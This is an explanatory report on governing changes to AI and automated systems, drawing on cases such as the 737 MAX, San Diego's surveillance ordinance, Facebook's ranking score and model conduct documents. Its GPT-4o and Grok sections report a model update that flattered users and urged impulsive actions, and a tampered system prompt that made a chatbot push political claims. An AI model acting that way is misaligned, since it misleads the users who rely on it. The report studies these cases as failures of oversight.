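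Many less popular models have no card at all. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lack one and that fewer than 15% report accuracy. Existing cards often omit details about training. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that about 80% of 500 manually inspected cards gave no insight into the specific training process. Choi and colleagues looked at the cards of 300 fine-tuned language models in October 2026 and found only three that reported results from more than one training run. None stated how often training failed.

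Records also tend to shrink as people adapt a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models, found that an original model's card is on average roughly twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. The shorter card may just avoid repeating the original, but the adapted model is usually closer to a particular use, so a reviewer would want more information about it, especially what changed.

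Large companies do not seem to be setting a better example. Stanford (2025) reported that 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100 on its index of transparency about foundation models, compared with 58 the year before. The two averages are not directly comparable because Stanford had changed the criteria and added companies. However, some individual scores fell sharply, such as Meta's, which went from 60 to 31.

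It is harder to tell whether records are up to date. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found changes to the documentation files of about 26% of 52,227 models. The documentation for the other 74% may still be current, because many developers put a new version on a separate page instead of updating the old one. A reviewer then has to piece the history together from several pages. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) states that major updates to a model rarely lead to updates of its documentation.

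*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, cites a field study in which evaluation results were ambiguous because the team had poorly documented how it chose its metrics. Missing records often make it harder for one team to take over another's work, and anyone who moves a system to a new domain is in roughly the same position. Practitioners also report struggling to keep records current when models change quickly.

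In interviews for *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of how teams comply with the AI Act, developers said one documentation requirement had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance and worried about the effort of maintaining the documentation. *TechOps* (2025), which tested documentation templates with users, found that many practitioners did not know what records the Act requires. There is much less evidence on whether good records change reviewers' decisions.

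### Does documentation bind anyone?

One objection to all these documents is that an organisation can fill them in and carry on as before. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) makes a version of this argument, even though Gilbert is also the lead author of the Reward Reports proposal. The paper discusses environmental impact statements, which US law has required for major projects since 1970. These statements were supposed to inform decisions but came to be used to justify the projects they described.

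Mehta and colleagues suggest that Canada's impact assessment for automated decisions may also work mainly as a bureaucratic rubber stamp. It includes questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", which officials answer yes or no without elaborating. They also cite an analysis of a filing on the "hot search" algorithm of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. The filing was so general that someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could have guessed its contents.

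A stated purpose may not bind later users. A developer can write in a model card that nobody should use its model to select employees, but Chae and colleagues argue that such a restriction is generally unenforceable unless it is part of a binding licence. They found that 61.4% of the 500 models they examined had permissive open-source licences, which allow few restrictions on use.

Gilbert and colleagues reply in their white paper that records open decisions to audit and legal challenge. They call Reward Reports "design receipts", which someone harmed by a system could use to show which design choice led to the harm and that the designers had considered an alternative. The environmental statements offer some support for this, because the law also required agencies to respond formally to every public comment, which opened up decisions they had previously made in private. But that openness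 came from a duty to answer outsiders, which a company that keeps its Reward Report to itself does not have.

The reply is also untested, since the white paper describes no lawsuit or audit that depended on a Reward Report. The prospect of litigation could make records worse if companies respond by writing as little as possible. A court can check events against a limit of five percentage points with a named approver and a date, but not against a vague promise to "monitor fairness". The AI Act's requirement for signed and dated test reports is useful for the same reason.

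The traffic example supports both the objection and the reply. Officials recorded the diesel problem on 1 April and saw its effect on traffic in May, but did nothing to correct it until residents complained in June. The changelog did not make them act, but it would show a court that they had known about the problem for ten weeks.

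## Review bodies and their power to refuse a new use

Better records would not have solved the diesel problem in the traffic example, because nobody had both the duty to read them and the authority to stop the controller. In many organisations that job belongs to a review body, such as an ethics committee, a team that checks models, or a public regulator. To stop an unsuitable new use, it needs:

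- notice of the change before it takes effect;
- knowledge of the new domain as well as the technology;
- independence from the people who gain by the change;
- power to refuse, so that the change cannot go ahead over its objection.

A review can be useless if it comes too late, or if the panel lacks relevant knowledge, independence or the power to refuse. Suppose a retailer asks a panel whether it may use its hiring tool to rank employees for promotion. If HR tells the panel only after the first round of promotions, a refusal means revoking them. A panel of data scientists might check the tool's accuracy and never learn that some managers write harsher performance reviews than others. If the panel's members report to the operations director, who wants the tool, they may hesitate to object. And if they can only advise, the director can go ahead despite their objections.

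### Research ethics boards

American rules on research with human subjects come closest to meeting all four requirements. A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve a study before it starts. Under section 46.108 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), researchers must report any proposed change and keep to the approved plan until the board approves the change. The only exception is a change needed to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support, and the FDA has a parallel rule for the trials it regulates.

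Unlike providers under the AI Act, researchers cannot decide for themselves that a change is too small to need approval. For minor changes, the board can use a faster procedure in which the chair or one experienced member reviews them alone. That reviewer can approve a change, but only the full board can reject it.

The exception covers only changes that protect participants. If a trial drug causes seizures, the researchers can stop giving it the same day, but good results in adults do not allow them to start giving it to teenagers. The board still examines an emergency change afterwards. University of Wisconsin IRB's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* requires researchers to report it within five business days for investigational devices and fourteen for other studies. Under Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research*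 (2025), the board must then decide whether the altered study is consistent with participants' continued welfare. A similar rule for automated systems would let an operator restrict a system at once but not widen its use. It would need some care in places like hospitals, where switching a system off can also be dangerous.

The review board can reject a study, and the institution's officials cannot overrule that decision, though they can block a study the board has approved. The board's members must have varied backgrounds and include at least one person whose main concerns are not scientific, and the board can bring in outside experts. It is less independent than this power suggests, because all but one of its members can be colleagues of the researchers, and the institution benefits from research grants. Members may not vote on their own studies, and at least one must have no other tie to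 the institution.

Review boards learn of changes to a study from the researchers themselves. To reduce this dependence, eCFR's *IRB functions and operations*, the FDA version of the rule, requires boards to decide which studies need confirmation from another source that nothing material has changed.

The rule's main limitation is that it covers only research. A hospital studying a sepsis model may need the board's approval to change the model, but can generally make changes in routine care without asking the board.

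### Effective challenge in banks

Banks depend on models to price loans and estimate losses, and their supervisors expect somebody to question those models, which is usually called "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes to a model. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the model changed. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011.

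SR 26-2 warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and that even a sound, accurate model can be high-risk if a bank misapplies it. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, sound practice "involves considering additional analysis" of the new use and its limitations, and reviewing the existing controls.

Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which customers will respond to a credit card offer, and a manager wants to use it to set credit limits. An error in marketing wastes a letter, but an error in lending can cost the bank money or deny credit to someone who would have repaid. Reviewers have a reason to look at the model again because the guidance bases a model's importance partly on its purpose. A model that needed little attention when used for marketing may need a full validation for lending. But the wording is weak, because a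 bank that considered further analysis and decided against it would still have followed the guidance literally.

Validation of a bank's model "generally occurs" before its first use, but an urgent business need can justify using the model before it is validated. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception is much wider than the one for research, which covers only emergencies that endanger participants.

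The 2011 guidance said that reviewers challenge models more strongly when they are separate from the developers and their pay encourages it. SR 26-2 still mentions conflicts of interest, but it gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to organisational structure. This gives smaller banks some flexibility, although a rigorous reviewer who reports to the model's sponsor may still find it hard to refuse a new use.

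SR 26-2 is not binding. It states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to choose suitable controls for these systems under their own risk practices.

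The guidance excludes the systems that are easiest to repurpose. It covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that reads the model's scores and drafts lending decisions, although staff could give that agent a different job by rewriting its instructions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, announced a plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds.

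### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to refuse when Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX. Its main difficulty was that the people who needed to know about a change were unaware of it.

The MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they can push the plane's nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

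Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only if the aircraft had a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger it, and it could act repeatedly. Its field of use had changed too, because it could now operate in the minutes after take-off, when pilots have little height to recover.

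The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found in 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments, or identified how the changes to MCAS might add to the crew's workload. The assessments relied on pilots reacting quickly to a malfunction, and federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, before the extension, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee disclosed the test in its final report in September 2020, and found that Boeing had not told the FAA about it.

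The FAA did not get a full account of the extension either. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing it. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not, nor did the staff responsible for approving pilot training. In the same month that it extended MCAS, Boeing asked to leave the function out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. (Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.)

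A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing's description of MCAS may have helped it escape attention. The committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which staff considered presenting it as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. Proposers face the same temptation under any trigger rule that lets them classify their own changes.

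The reviewers also lacked independence. According to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, the FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do some of the certification work on its behalf, which the committee's preliminary report called an inherent conflict of interest. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", although those disputes concerned rudder cables and lightning protection rather than MCAS. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but the inspector general and the international panel support its account of the missing documents.

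The FAA grounded the MAX from March 2019 to November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, act only once each time the angle of attack became too high, and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required simulator training. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The Act also requires the FAA to approve each company employee who works on the agency's behalf, and it sets penalties for managers who interfere with them.

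### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego's streetlights gained a new use without any change to the equipment. In December 2016, the city council approved a lighting project that cost about $30 million, to be paid back from energy savings over thirteen years. The Next Web (2020) reports that about $10 million of this went on sensors meant to provide data on things like traffic and parking. Fortune (2017) reports that the council did not discuss privacy, and quotes a description of the sensors' output as "anonymous data with no personal identifiers".

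But the sensors included cameras. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by a group that campaigned against the city's cameras, reports that the police took well over a year to realise this. From August 2018, they used footage from about 3,000 streetlights in criminal investigations. They had permission from City Hall, according to Voice of San Diego, but crime-fighting had never come up when the city bought the system. Some of the footage later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. After protests about privacy, the city shut the cameras off in 2020.

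In August 2022, the San Diego City Council adopted the TRUST ordinance on surveillance technology, and the city gained a Privacy Advisory Board to review such technology. The amended text, in the council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), requires city staff to get the council's approval before they use a technology "for a purpose, in a manner, or in a location" that its approved policy does not describe. Under that rule, the police could not have started using traffic cameras for investigations the way they did. To approve a use, the council must find that its benefits outweigh its costs, that it will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no effective alternative is cheaper and less intrusive. People harmed by a material violation can sue the city.

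Staff must also report every year on updates that expand or reduce what a technology can do. In *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board tells departments to include vendors' changes, and to ask the vendor if they do not know of any. The board says it is "no longer acceptable practice" to leave a vendor to maintain a system without close monitoring.

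The board is told about a proposal but cannot refuse it. It can support the proposal, suggest changes, object or take no position, but the council decides. If the board does not act within 90 days, staff can go to the council without its advice. The table shows what happened when the police sought to bring cameras back, this time with automated licence plate readers from Flock Safety. It draws on the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024) and two KPBS reports, *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024) and *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025).

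| Date | Position of the privacy board | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Unanimously advised the council to reject the cameras and plate readers | The council approved them in August for 500 streetlights |
| July 2024 | Could not meet, because vacancies left it without a quorum | Police used the ordinance's emergency clause to deploy cameras at 14 sites before the Pride festival |
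| November 2025 | Advised the council to stop the plate readers until the police met several conditions | The council kept them in December, by five votes to three |

The emergency clause covers dangers such as death, serious injury or imminent major damage to property. The date of a festival is known well in advance, so there should have been time for an ordinary review, although the police may have had a particular threat in mind. Privacy advocates blamed the board's vacancies on the mayor, whose own police department it reviewed. A board can therefore lose its independence through appointments even if nobody pressures its members.

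The board also had limited information. In its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board told the council that the city had no paid professional privacy staff and that nobody at the city seemed to be reviewing Flock's security audits. It wanted Flock to confirm in writing that no unreported third party had accessed the data. It also asked for context because the police had reported that plate readers helped in 11 homicides but hadn't given the total number of homicides.

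The council had already narrowed the ordinance in 2024. One new exemption covers software that the police use to analyse approved or exempt technology and its data. Council member Sean Elo-Rivera objected that such software "supercharges" what the city has approved (KPBS, 2024). His objection is strong because new software can put old footage to a different use without anyone installing a camera.

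On 16 November 2026, less than a year after the December vote, the council withdrew authorisation for the plate readers by seven votes to none, with two members absent, and for the streetlight cameras by five to two. Three members who had supported the plate readers in 2025 changed their minds, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Two did so after learning that police had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The police replied that they had used the readers in six misconduct investigations and that their policy allowed this.

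That dispute was about a new use, because a tool presented to the public as a way to fight crime had also become a way to discipline staff. The ordinance exempts surveillance technology used to investigate city employees, so it is unclear whether the police needed new approval. Exempting technology by purpose is risky when one system can serve several purposes.

By noon the next day, all but two administrators in the police department had lost access. On 20 November, Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its services. The company that supplied the cameras is to remove them. The ordinance and the board remain in place, and the council renewed its authorisation for dozens of other police technologies. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026), the board had a quorum in July and still had 24 technologies from about 11 departments to review.

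The shutdown is poor evidence that the board's advice works, since the council had rejected the same advice a year earlier and acted after a scandal and a public campaign. But the ordinance requires an annual review, which gave the council a chance each year to withdraw its approval.

### Advice without a veto

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019, it accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In spring 2022, the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers, which Axon intended for situations where an officer might otherwise fire a gun.

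A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had not reviewed this use, which would put the drones around children, and members had asked the company to hold back before it made the announcement. Within days, Axon had paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members had resigned.

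The board had some knowledge and independence, since its members included outside experts on policing, civil liberties and technology. But it had very little notice of the school plan and no power to refuse it. The pause came amid wide public criticism, so it is hard to know how much the resignations contributed. Resigning is a weak substitute for a veto, because members can do it only once and the company then loses its most critical reviewers. The earlier success did not last either, as police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition in December 2025.

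Canada's federal government also relies on advice, but with more procedure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) explains how agencies should get outside experts to examine a system before launch. Systems at the lowest impact level are exempt. Those at levels 2 and 3 need at least one expert reviewer, and those at level 4 need at least two independent reports. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant work experience, though the department may accept a combination of education and experience instead. The review should draw on both technical and ethical expertise. The guide also recommends consulting people whom the system will affect, who may know things about the domain that an engineer does not.

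The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. To limit this conflict of interest, the guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Reviewers can identify "major issues" that often require substantial changes before launch, but the department can reject their recommendations if it gives a reason. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production, but it doesn't have to publish its response. The public might therefore learn that an expert objected but not why the department went ahead.

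Each report must include the date and the version of the model reviewed, which would help someone assess a later change. But the guide is designed for the launch of a system and does not set out a new peer review for each new use.

### Do review boards change decisions?

There is little systematic evidence on how AI review boards affect deployment. No study appears to compare similar organisations with and without a board and count the deployments each stopped or altered.

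The nearest evidence comes from research funding. IRBs may not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, so Stanford University created a separate panel to review the wider risks of AI projects. Researchers could not receive their grants until they had completed the review. The panel examined 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey felt that it had influenced the design of their project. This suggests that a review can affect plans at an early stage when funding depends on it. However, the survey recorded researchers' own impressions, the programme had no comparison group, and changing a proposal is easier than stopping a product that already has customers.

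There is little evidence about how well even IRBs, which have existed for decades, protect participants. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the responsible federal agencies had not assessed this.

A review body can change proposals without refusing any, so counting refusals would not fully measure its influence. In December 2025, San Diego's council approved all 54 police surveillance policies before it, 52 of them unanimously. The review may have been a formality, or the police may have dropped or improved their weaker proposals beforehand. The privacy board did report that the police had worked closely with it to improve their annual report on plate readers. A better measure would compare each proposal as staff first submitted it with the version that went into use, and record which changes the reviewers had asked for.

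### Delay and cost

Critics usually object that review is slow and expensive. When San Diego considered its ordinance, the city's Office of the Independent Budget Analyst listed staff time, consultants, possible legal liabilities and disruption if existing technology failed to get approval. StateScoop reports that the city had about 300 technologies to review and had not fully reviewed any when the council extended the deadline to September 2026. Several residents called the ordinance a waste of resources, and some community meetings had low turnout.

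Delay can also harm the people a system might help. San Diego's police credited plate readers with assisting more than 600 investigations in about a year and a half. At that rate, a 90-day wait would have affected about 100 investigations. The police figures do not show how many of these would have succeeded without the readers, which is one reason the board asked for better data, but some would probably have failed.

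Much of the delay in San Diego came from asking one volunteer board to examine everything from library software to police cameras. A review body can work faster if it concentrates on the most important changes. IRBs let one person approve minor changes, and Canada requires no peer review at the lowest impact level. Under San Diego's ordinance, the board must rank existing technologies by their potential impact on civil rights and liberties. For the retailer's hiring tool, a single reviewer could approve an update to the settings screen within a day, while a proposal to use the tool for promotions would go to the full panel.

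Skipping review can be expensive too. San Diego spent about $10 million on sensors and turned off their cameras within four years, partly because nobody had examined the police use beforehand. But review saves money only if the people in charge act on its findings. The city's second system went through the whole process, cost about $3.5 million to install and relocate, and is also being taken down.

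A deadline for reviewers seems a reasonable compromise, but much depends on what happens when they miss it. In San Diego, a proposal can go to the council without the board's advice after 90 days, even if the board has been unable to meet because the mayor has not filled its seats. Treating a missed deadline as permission makes sense for a minor update. But if a new use could deprive people of their jobs or liberty, it is safer to limit the system to its approved use until somebody has reviewed the new one, and to give whoever appoints the reviewers a deadline as well.

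## Who may change the objective or the permitted uses

An organisation has to decide who can change a system's objective or permitted uses, and prevent anyone else from changing them. Otherwise, people can make changes that a review body has refused. For example, if the retailer's panel rejected the plan to use the hiring tool for promotions, an HR manager with the right password could still connect the tool to staff records.

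### Four separate powers

Changing a running system involves the powers to propose a change, approve it, install it, and stop the system if something goes wrong. The table shows how the retailer might divide these four powers.

| Power | Who could hold it | Technical control |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Anyone in HR, or the vendor | Proposers work on a copy and cannot alter the live tool |
| Approve | A named member of the review panel from outside HR | The software rejects an approval from the person who made the proposal |
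| Install | The IT department | The live tool accepts only versions that carry an approval |
| Stop | HR, IT and the compliance officer, each acting alone | A switch that restores the last approved version |

People who propose a change usually believe in it already, and their bonuses may depend on it, so they are poor choices to approve it. Someone who can both approve and install a change can make it first and justify it later. Whoever approved a change has a reason to leave it running, because stopping it means admitting a mistake.

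More people should have the power to stop a system than should have the other powers. If the compliance officer wrongly switches the hiring tool back to last month's version, applicants may wait a day, whereas a faulty version left running may reject hundreds of them. But, as with the emergency exception for research, this power should only let people return a system to an approved state. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to make a change quickly would have a reason to declare an emergency.

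Software teams already have the tools to enforce this division. They keep the system's code, scoring weights and written instructions in a version history, which records the author and date of every edit. A proposer edits a copy, and the software shows an approver which lines differ. Once the approver accepts, the release software computes a digital fingerprint of the approved files, and the live system rejects any files that don't match it. If the new version fails, staff can restore the old one from the history in minutes.

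These controls have weak points. An administrator may be able to switch them off, so a second person should get an alert whenever that happens. Two colleagues can also start approving each other's work without reading it. A version history doesn't show when unchanged software is put to a new use, so the retailer also has to control what the tool can access. For example, it can block access to staff records until the panel has approved using the tool for promotions.

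A small company may not have enough people for four separate roles. It could let one person propose and install changes, as long as someone else must approve them and any colleague can stop them.

### GPT-4o: testers without a veto

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traces the problem partly to a change in the model's objective.

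During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates the model's answers with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but the effect is like that of changing the scoring weights in the hiring tool. A flattering answer can move ahead of a frank one even though neither answer's scores have changed.

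OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It decided to launch the update on the basis of those results, and later described this as "the wrong call".

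The user trial could not have settled the matter, because it had the same flaw as the new reward signal. Both measured whether people liked the answers.

The testers had the expertise for effective challenge but lacked the standing to get the model changed. Some safety tests could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users. People had also begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI writes it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does little damage when a user shares a poem but can be dangerous when they describe a plan to stop taking medication.

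The power to stop worked better. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Even those few days were long enough to affect many people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

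OpenAI then promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a release even if user trials look good, and testers' judgement counts for more. The company also promised to announce subtle updates and their known limitations. These are sensible responses, but OpenAI wrote them a week after the failure. It still proposes, approves and installs each change itself, and it offered outsiders no way to check whether it keeps its promises.

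### Grok: a review process that someone bypassed

OpenAI's managers made a bad decision through their normal process, whereas somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bypassed the process. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X, according to a statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The new instruction required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions.

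xAI had a review process for such changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company's software let somebody install a change without the required approval. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored certain sources in February.

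A system prompt needs especially strict controls because a new line in it can change the answers everybody receives within minutes, without retraining. A new reward signal affects users only after training and testing, which gives colleagues time to object.

After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts so that the public could comment on every change. This helps outsiders notice changes, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. The company did not name the person responsible, and nobody outside xAI can tell whether a junior employee found a gap in the software or a senior one had permission to skip the check. A software fix would solve only the first problem.

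The new measures did not prevent a different failure in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update that had left outdated code active for 16 hours.

### Facebook: an objective set from the top

Facebook's chief executive changed its objective openly in 2018, so access controls would have made little difference. On 11 January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and argued that the change would be good for them.

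Engineers turned this goal into a score. The Wall Street Journal described it in September 2021, using internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji 5 and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Without those adjustments, a post about a bake sale with 100 likes and 2 significant comments would score 160 points, while a post that started a quarrel, with 20 likes and 20 significant comments, would score 620. The score was a proxy for meaningful interaction, and an angry comment could earn as many points as a kind one.

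Facebook's researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy side effects on political content and news. Some European political parties told the company they had shifted towards more negative posts because those now did better. Staff had planned to remove the extra promotion for posts about politics and health that were likely to spread through long chains of resharing, and in 2020 they asked Zuckerberg to extend this beyond those topics. According to a manager's summary of the meeting, he was open to testing the extension but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions.

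The Facebook staff argued that the score was a poor measure, but their proposal had to pass a test based on that score. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it used users' approval to judge a model it had trained to win users' approval. Reviewers of a change of objective need at least one measure independent of both the old and new objectives. Facebook could have surveyed people on whether a conversation had been worth having.

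Facebook adjusted parts of the formula, and by September 2020 it had reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. A spokesman denied that a change in ranking was the source of the world's divisions, and some evidence supports him. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues described an experiment that removed reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment tested only resharing, and it began more than two years after the score came into use, so it cannot show what the 2018 change did. Haugen's documents are also limited as evidence, because they are only a selection of the company's internal records.

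Whatever the size of the harm, staff who wanted a different objective had to persuade Zuckerberg, who had chosen the existing one. He also controlled a majority of the shareholder votes, so the board could not easily overrule him. Restricting access can stop an engineer from editing a prompt at night, but only someone with independent authority, such as a regulator, can restrain a chief executive who sets the wrong goal.

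### Who writes the rules for a model's conduct

Several AI companies now publish documents describing how their models should behave. For a general-purpose model, such a document is the nearest thing to a written objective. Anyone who can amend it can indirectly change the specification of every product built on later versions of the model.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and issues dated revisions. The version of 18 December 2025 added principles for users under 18. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell with several colleagues. Microsoft followed in September with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide their development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

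| | Model Spec | Claude's constitution | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff, with comments from Claude models and outside experts | Microsoft AI |
| How it changes | Dated versions with a public history | Anthropic expects to revise it, and seeks Claude's views | Public consultation, then a revised version |
| Outside consent needed | No | No | No |

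Two of the documents also divide the power to change a model's permitted uses. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets some rules that no customer can override, a company that builds a product on the model can adjust others, and users can adjust the rest. Anthropic's constitution is similar. If the retailer built its hiring tool on either company's model, it could tell the model to discuss only job applications but could not remove the supplier's fixed prohibitions.

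In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers, compared their preferences with the Model Spec and adopted some changes. In Microsoft's consultation, anyone can comment on the company's code before it is used in training. In both cases the public can only propose changes, and the company decides which to accept. The Model Spec has no clause naming who must approve an amendment.

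Anthropic's constitution comes closest to acknowledging this problem. It gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when the parties instructing Claude disagree about safety. It also says that Anthropic has internal mechanisms to prevent those processes from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and that it aims to strengthen them. It doesn't describe the mechanisms in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they would work. The constitution is also written for Anthropic's mainstream models and doesn't fully fit some specialised ones.

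Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described the new code to Reuters as a constitution of sorts. The comparison is generous to all three companies, because a company can amend its own document whenever it likes. A national constitution is usually harder to amend than an ordinary law, so that the people in power cannot easily remove the limits on themselves.

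There are reasonable grounds for keeping these documents easy to amend. They are new, parts of them are probably mistaken, and requiring outside consent could leave a harmful instruction in place for months. But easy amendment could also let a company weaken a safeguard under pressure from a large customer or a government. To reduce that risk while keeping most of the flexibility, the company could name an approver, publish each change with its reasons, and wait a few weeks before training on any change that loosens a restriction.

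Each model's record should also state which version of the document the company used to train it. Amending the text does not alter a model already in use, so the published rules and the model's behaviour can diverge. They can diverge for other reasons too. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI concedes in its account that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own".

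### Risk roles in the EU code

European regulators have tried to influence how AI companies divide authority internally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Commitment 8 of that chapter concerns who manages systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with making biological weapons or loss of human control over AI.

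Measure 8.1 requires a company to define and allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in its safety framework. The code suggests who could hold each responsibility.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products |
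| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Reporting to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate |

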